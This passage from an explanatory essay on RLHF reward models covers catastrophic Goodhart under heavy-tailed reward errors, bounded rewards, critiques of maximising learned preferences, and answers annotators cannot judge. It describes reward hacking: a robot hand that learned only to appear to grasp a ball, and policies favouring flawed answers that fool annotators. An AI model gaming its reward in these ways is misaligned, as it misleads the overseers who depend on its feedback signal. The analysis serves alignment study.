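4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/q(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, q(t) = 1/t³, and a lighter tail, q(t) = exp(−t).

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, lighter tail |
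|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gains at least c = 10 in expected reward for almost no penalty, and the same holds for c = 10,000. No positive β prevents this. If the true utility V is light-tailed, it stays close to its starting value, because the policy hardly differs from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

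The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility V. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the true utility of the optimal policy rises, without limit if V has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under the reference policy that producing it 1% of the time would increase divergence by about 13 units, while increasing reward by about 0.02. They searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, but found no sign that current reward models fail in this way.

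Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the true utility, and one of their examples shows that even slight dependence can limit the gain from optimisation. In this example, the true utility V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for answers with V below −1 or above 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre answers in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but an extremely high learned reward is far more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre answer than from an extremely good answer. Strong optimisation therefore selects mediocre answers, and the average true utility approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. If the large errors affected only answers with V between −2 and −1, the average true utility would rise at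 first and then fall towards −1, below its starting value of zero.

Heavy tails cause as much trouble for the evidence reading. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so the posterior doesn't exist. Conditioning on a high learned reward doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger assumptions, the average true utility of answers with a learned reward above t approaches the reference policy's average as t grows, because a very high learned reward nearly always comes from an extreme error.

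But the evidence reading also suggests a remedy. A real likelihood can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed zero, and a reward with an upper limit has no heavy upper tail. Wang and colleagues' transformed reward, the log-probability of beating a reference answer, has such a limit. If B is the reference answer, the garbled answer's learned chance of winning is 98%, compared with 75% for A. At β = 0.25 the policy then produces the garbled answer 0.07% of the time instead of 95.6%. If β fell to 0.03, however, the garbled answer would again be the most common.

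Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but they note a drawback if the reward is meant as a utility. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses. Someone who reads r as a utility therefore needs to know that the extreme rewards are errors before capping them.

### From how annotators choose to what a system should do

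Hedges and priors determine how far to optimise, and leave open whether the learned reward is worth pursuing at all. On this point the readings make different kinds of claim. The utility reading is normative: r measures how good an answer is for someone, so more of it is better. The log-likelihood readings begin with a descriptive claim, that r records how annotators choose. Good predictions of held-out comparisons support the descriptive claim. Getting from there to the normative one takes several steps:

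1. Annotators choose some answers over others at certain rates.
2. These choices express what the annotators prefer.
3. One number per answer can represent those preferences.
4. What the annotators prefer is good for the people the system serves.
5. The system should produce as much of this good as it can, on average.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes every step after the first in the argument that the system should maximise the expected learned reward.

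Annotators often judge answers by a standard developers give them, such as how well an answer follows the instructions or which of two answers is less harmful, rather than by their own preferences. An annotator may mark a refusal as less harmful even though, as a user, they would want the information. Annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as being swayed by how a question is framed, which random noise models poorly. Tan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell preferences from mistakes. Without further assumptions, someone who competently pursues a goal looks the same as someone who wants the opposite and always fails.

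If we represent preferences with a single number, we assume that people can always weigh one value against another. Tan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income in the second country would settle the choice, but the person might still prefer neither. If annotators split evenly on such a choice, the learned reward gives both options the same score.

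People can also prefer things that aren't good. They may get used to oppressive conditions and stop wanting anything better, or want something that wrongs others. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that preference doesn't settle whether the model should write them. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system that follows their judgements of harm will discriminate in that way.

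Finally, Tan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. An agent that cannot rank every pair of options can still avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. They would instead align a system with standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through the choice between the two countries without trying to optimise their life.

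Some of these objections matter more in practice than others. Tan and colleagues accept that people weigh their values against each other in narrow tasks such as travel planning or mathematics homework, and that a single reward can be appropriate there. The gap between what annotators choose and what is good is harder to limit to particular tasks, because it can appear wherever annotators make mistakes or apply the wrong standard.

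A defender of learning from preferences can treat choices as evidence of what is good without claiming that they define it. Tan and colleagues take a similar view, describing elicited preferences as information about what people care about and, in RLHF, as data for learning standards such as helpfulness. On this view, the quality of the evidence depends on how the developer obtained it. A choice is better evidence when the annotator is informed, has had time to think and understands the question.

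In this reply, the hypotheses are claims about value, such as "A is better than B", whereas in the evidence reading of the KL-regularised objective they are answers. Suppose annotators identify the better of two answers 75% of the time, and A and B are equally likely beforehand to be better. If two independent annotators both choose A, the probability that A is better is 90%. The log-odds of 2.197 measure confidence that A is better and give no reason to produce B 10% of the time. If mistakes are equally harmful either way, the system should always give A. If A would do ten times as much harm when it is worse as it does good when it is better, the system should give B, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 is negative.

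A learned reward can be a log-likelihood even when the policy maximises expected value. The developer still has to supply the sizes of the gains and losses, because the choices the reward was learned from don't reveal them.

The log-likelihood readings need a normative premise too. Even if p* describes the annotators perfectly, the developer needs a further reason to sample from it, such as wanting to represent the range of the annotators' views. Likewise, a posterior is worth using only if the developer has a reason to want answers that meet the condition.

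### Answers that annotators can't judge

Comparisons can train a system to write better answers than any annotator could, as long as annotators can still recognise which answer is better. When they can't, the learned reward can favour the worse answer. Suppose a model produces two long proofs, one correct and one with a hidden gap but a clearer style, and annotators choose the flawed proof 75% of the time. The learned reward is then 1.099 higher for the flawed proof, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that difference more precise. Gao and colleagues mention a real case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

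Under the utility reading, this correctly counts as an error, because the better proof has the higher value whatever annotators think. But the reading provides no way to find that value, and maximising the learned reward makes things worse. One response, which Tan and colleagues consider a partial solution, is to aim for the preferences people would have if they knew more or had thought longer. They also suggest that, for moral questions far from past human experience, people may need systems that can produce or check long chains of reasoning about values. Either way, developers have to model how better-informed judgements would differ from the ones they have collected.

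Under the density reading, the goal is to reproduce the annotators' distribution, p*. If annotators can't tell a correct proof from an incorrect one, p* gives the two equal probability. A system that samples from p* won't search for the proof that best exploits the annotators' blind spots, but it will reproduce those blind spots as often as they occur.

Under the evidence reading, the trained policy falls back on the reference policy when annotators can't distinguish two answers, because the answers' rewards are equal and their proportions don't change. If the reference policy learned from many correct proofs, this may be better than relying on the annotators' judgement. But using the reference policy as a prior also makes it hard to go far beyond human work. Suppose the reference policy produces a brilliant answer one time in a million, and every other answer has a reward of zero. For the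 trained policy to give the brilliant answer half the time at β = 1, that answer's reward must be 13.8, so annotators would have to choose it in all but about one in a million comparisons. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1.38 is enough, and annotators need to choose it only 80% of the time. But then an equally rare wrong answer that persuades annotators 80% of the time also becomes a million times more likely relative to ordinary answers.
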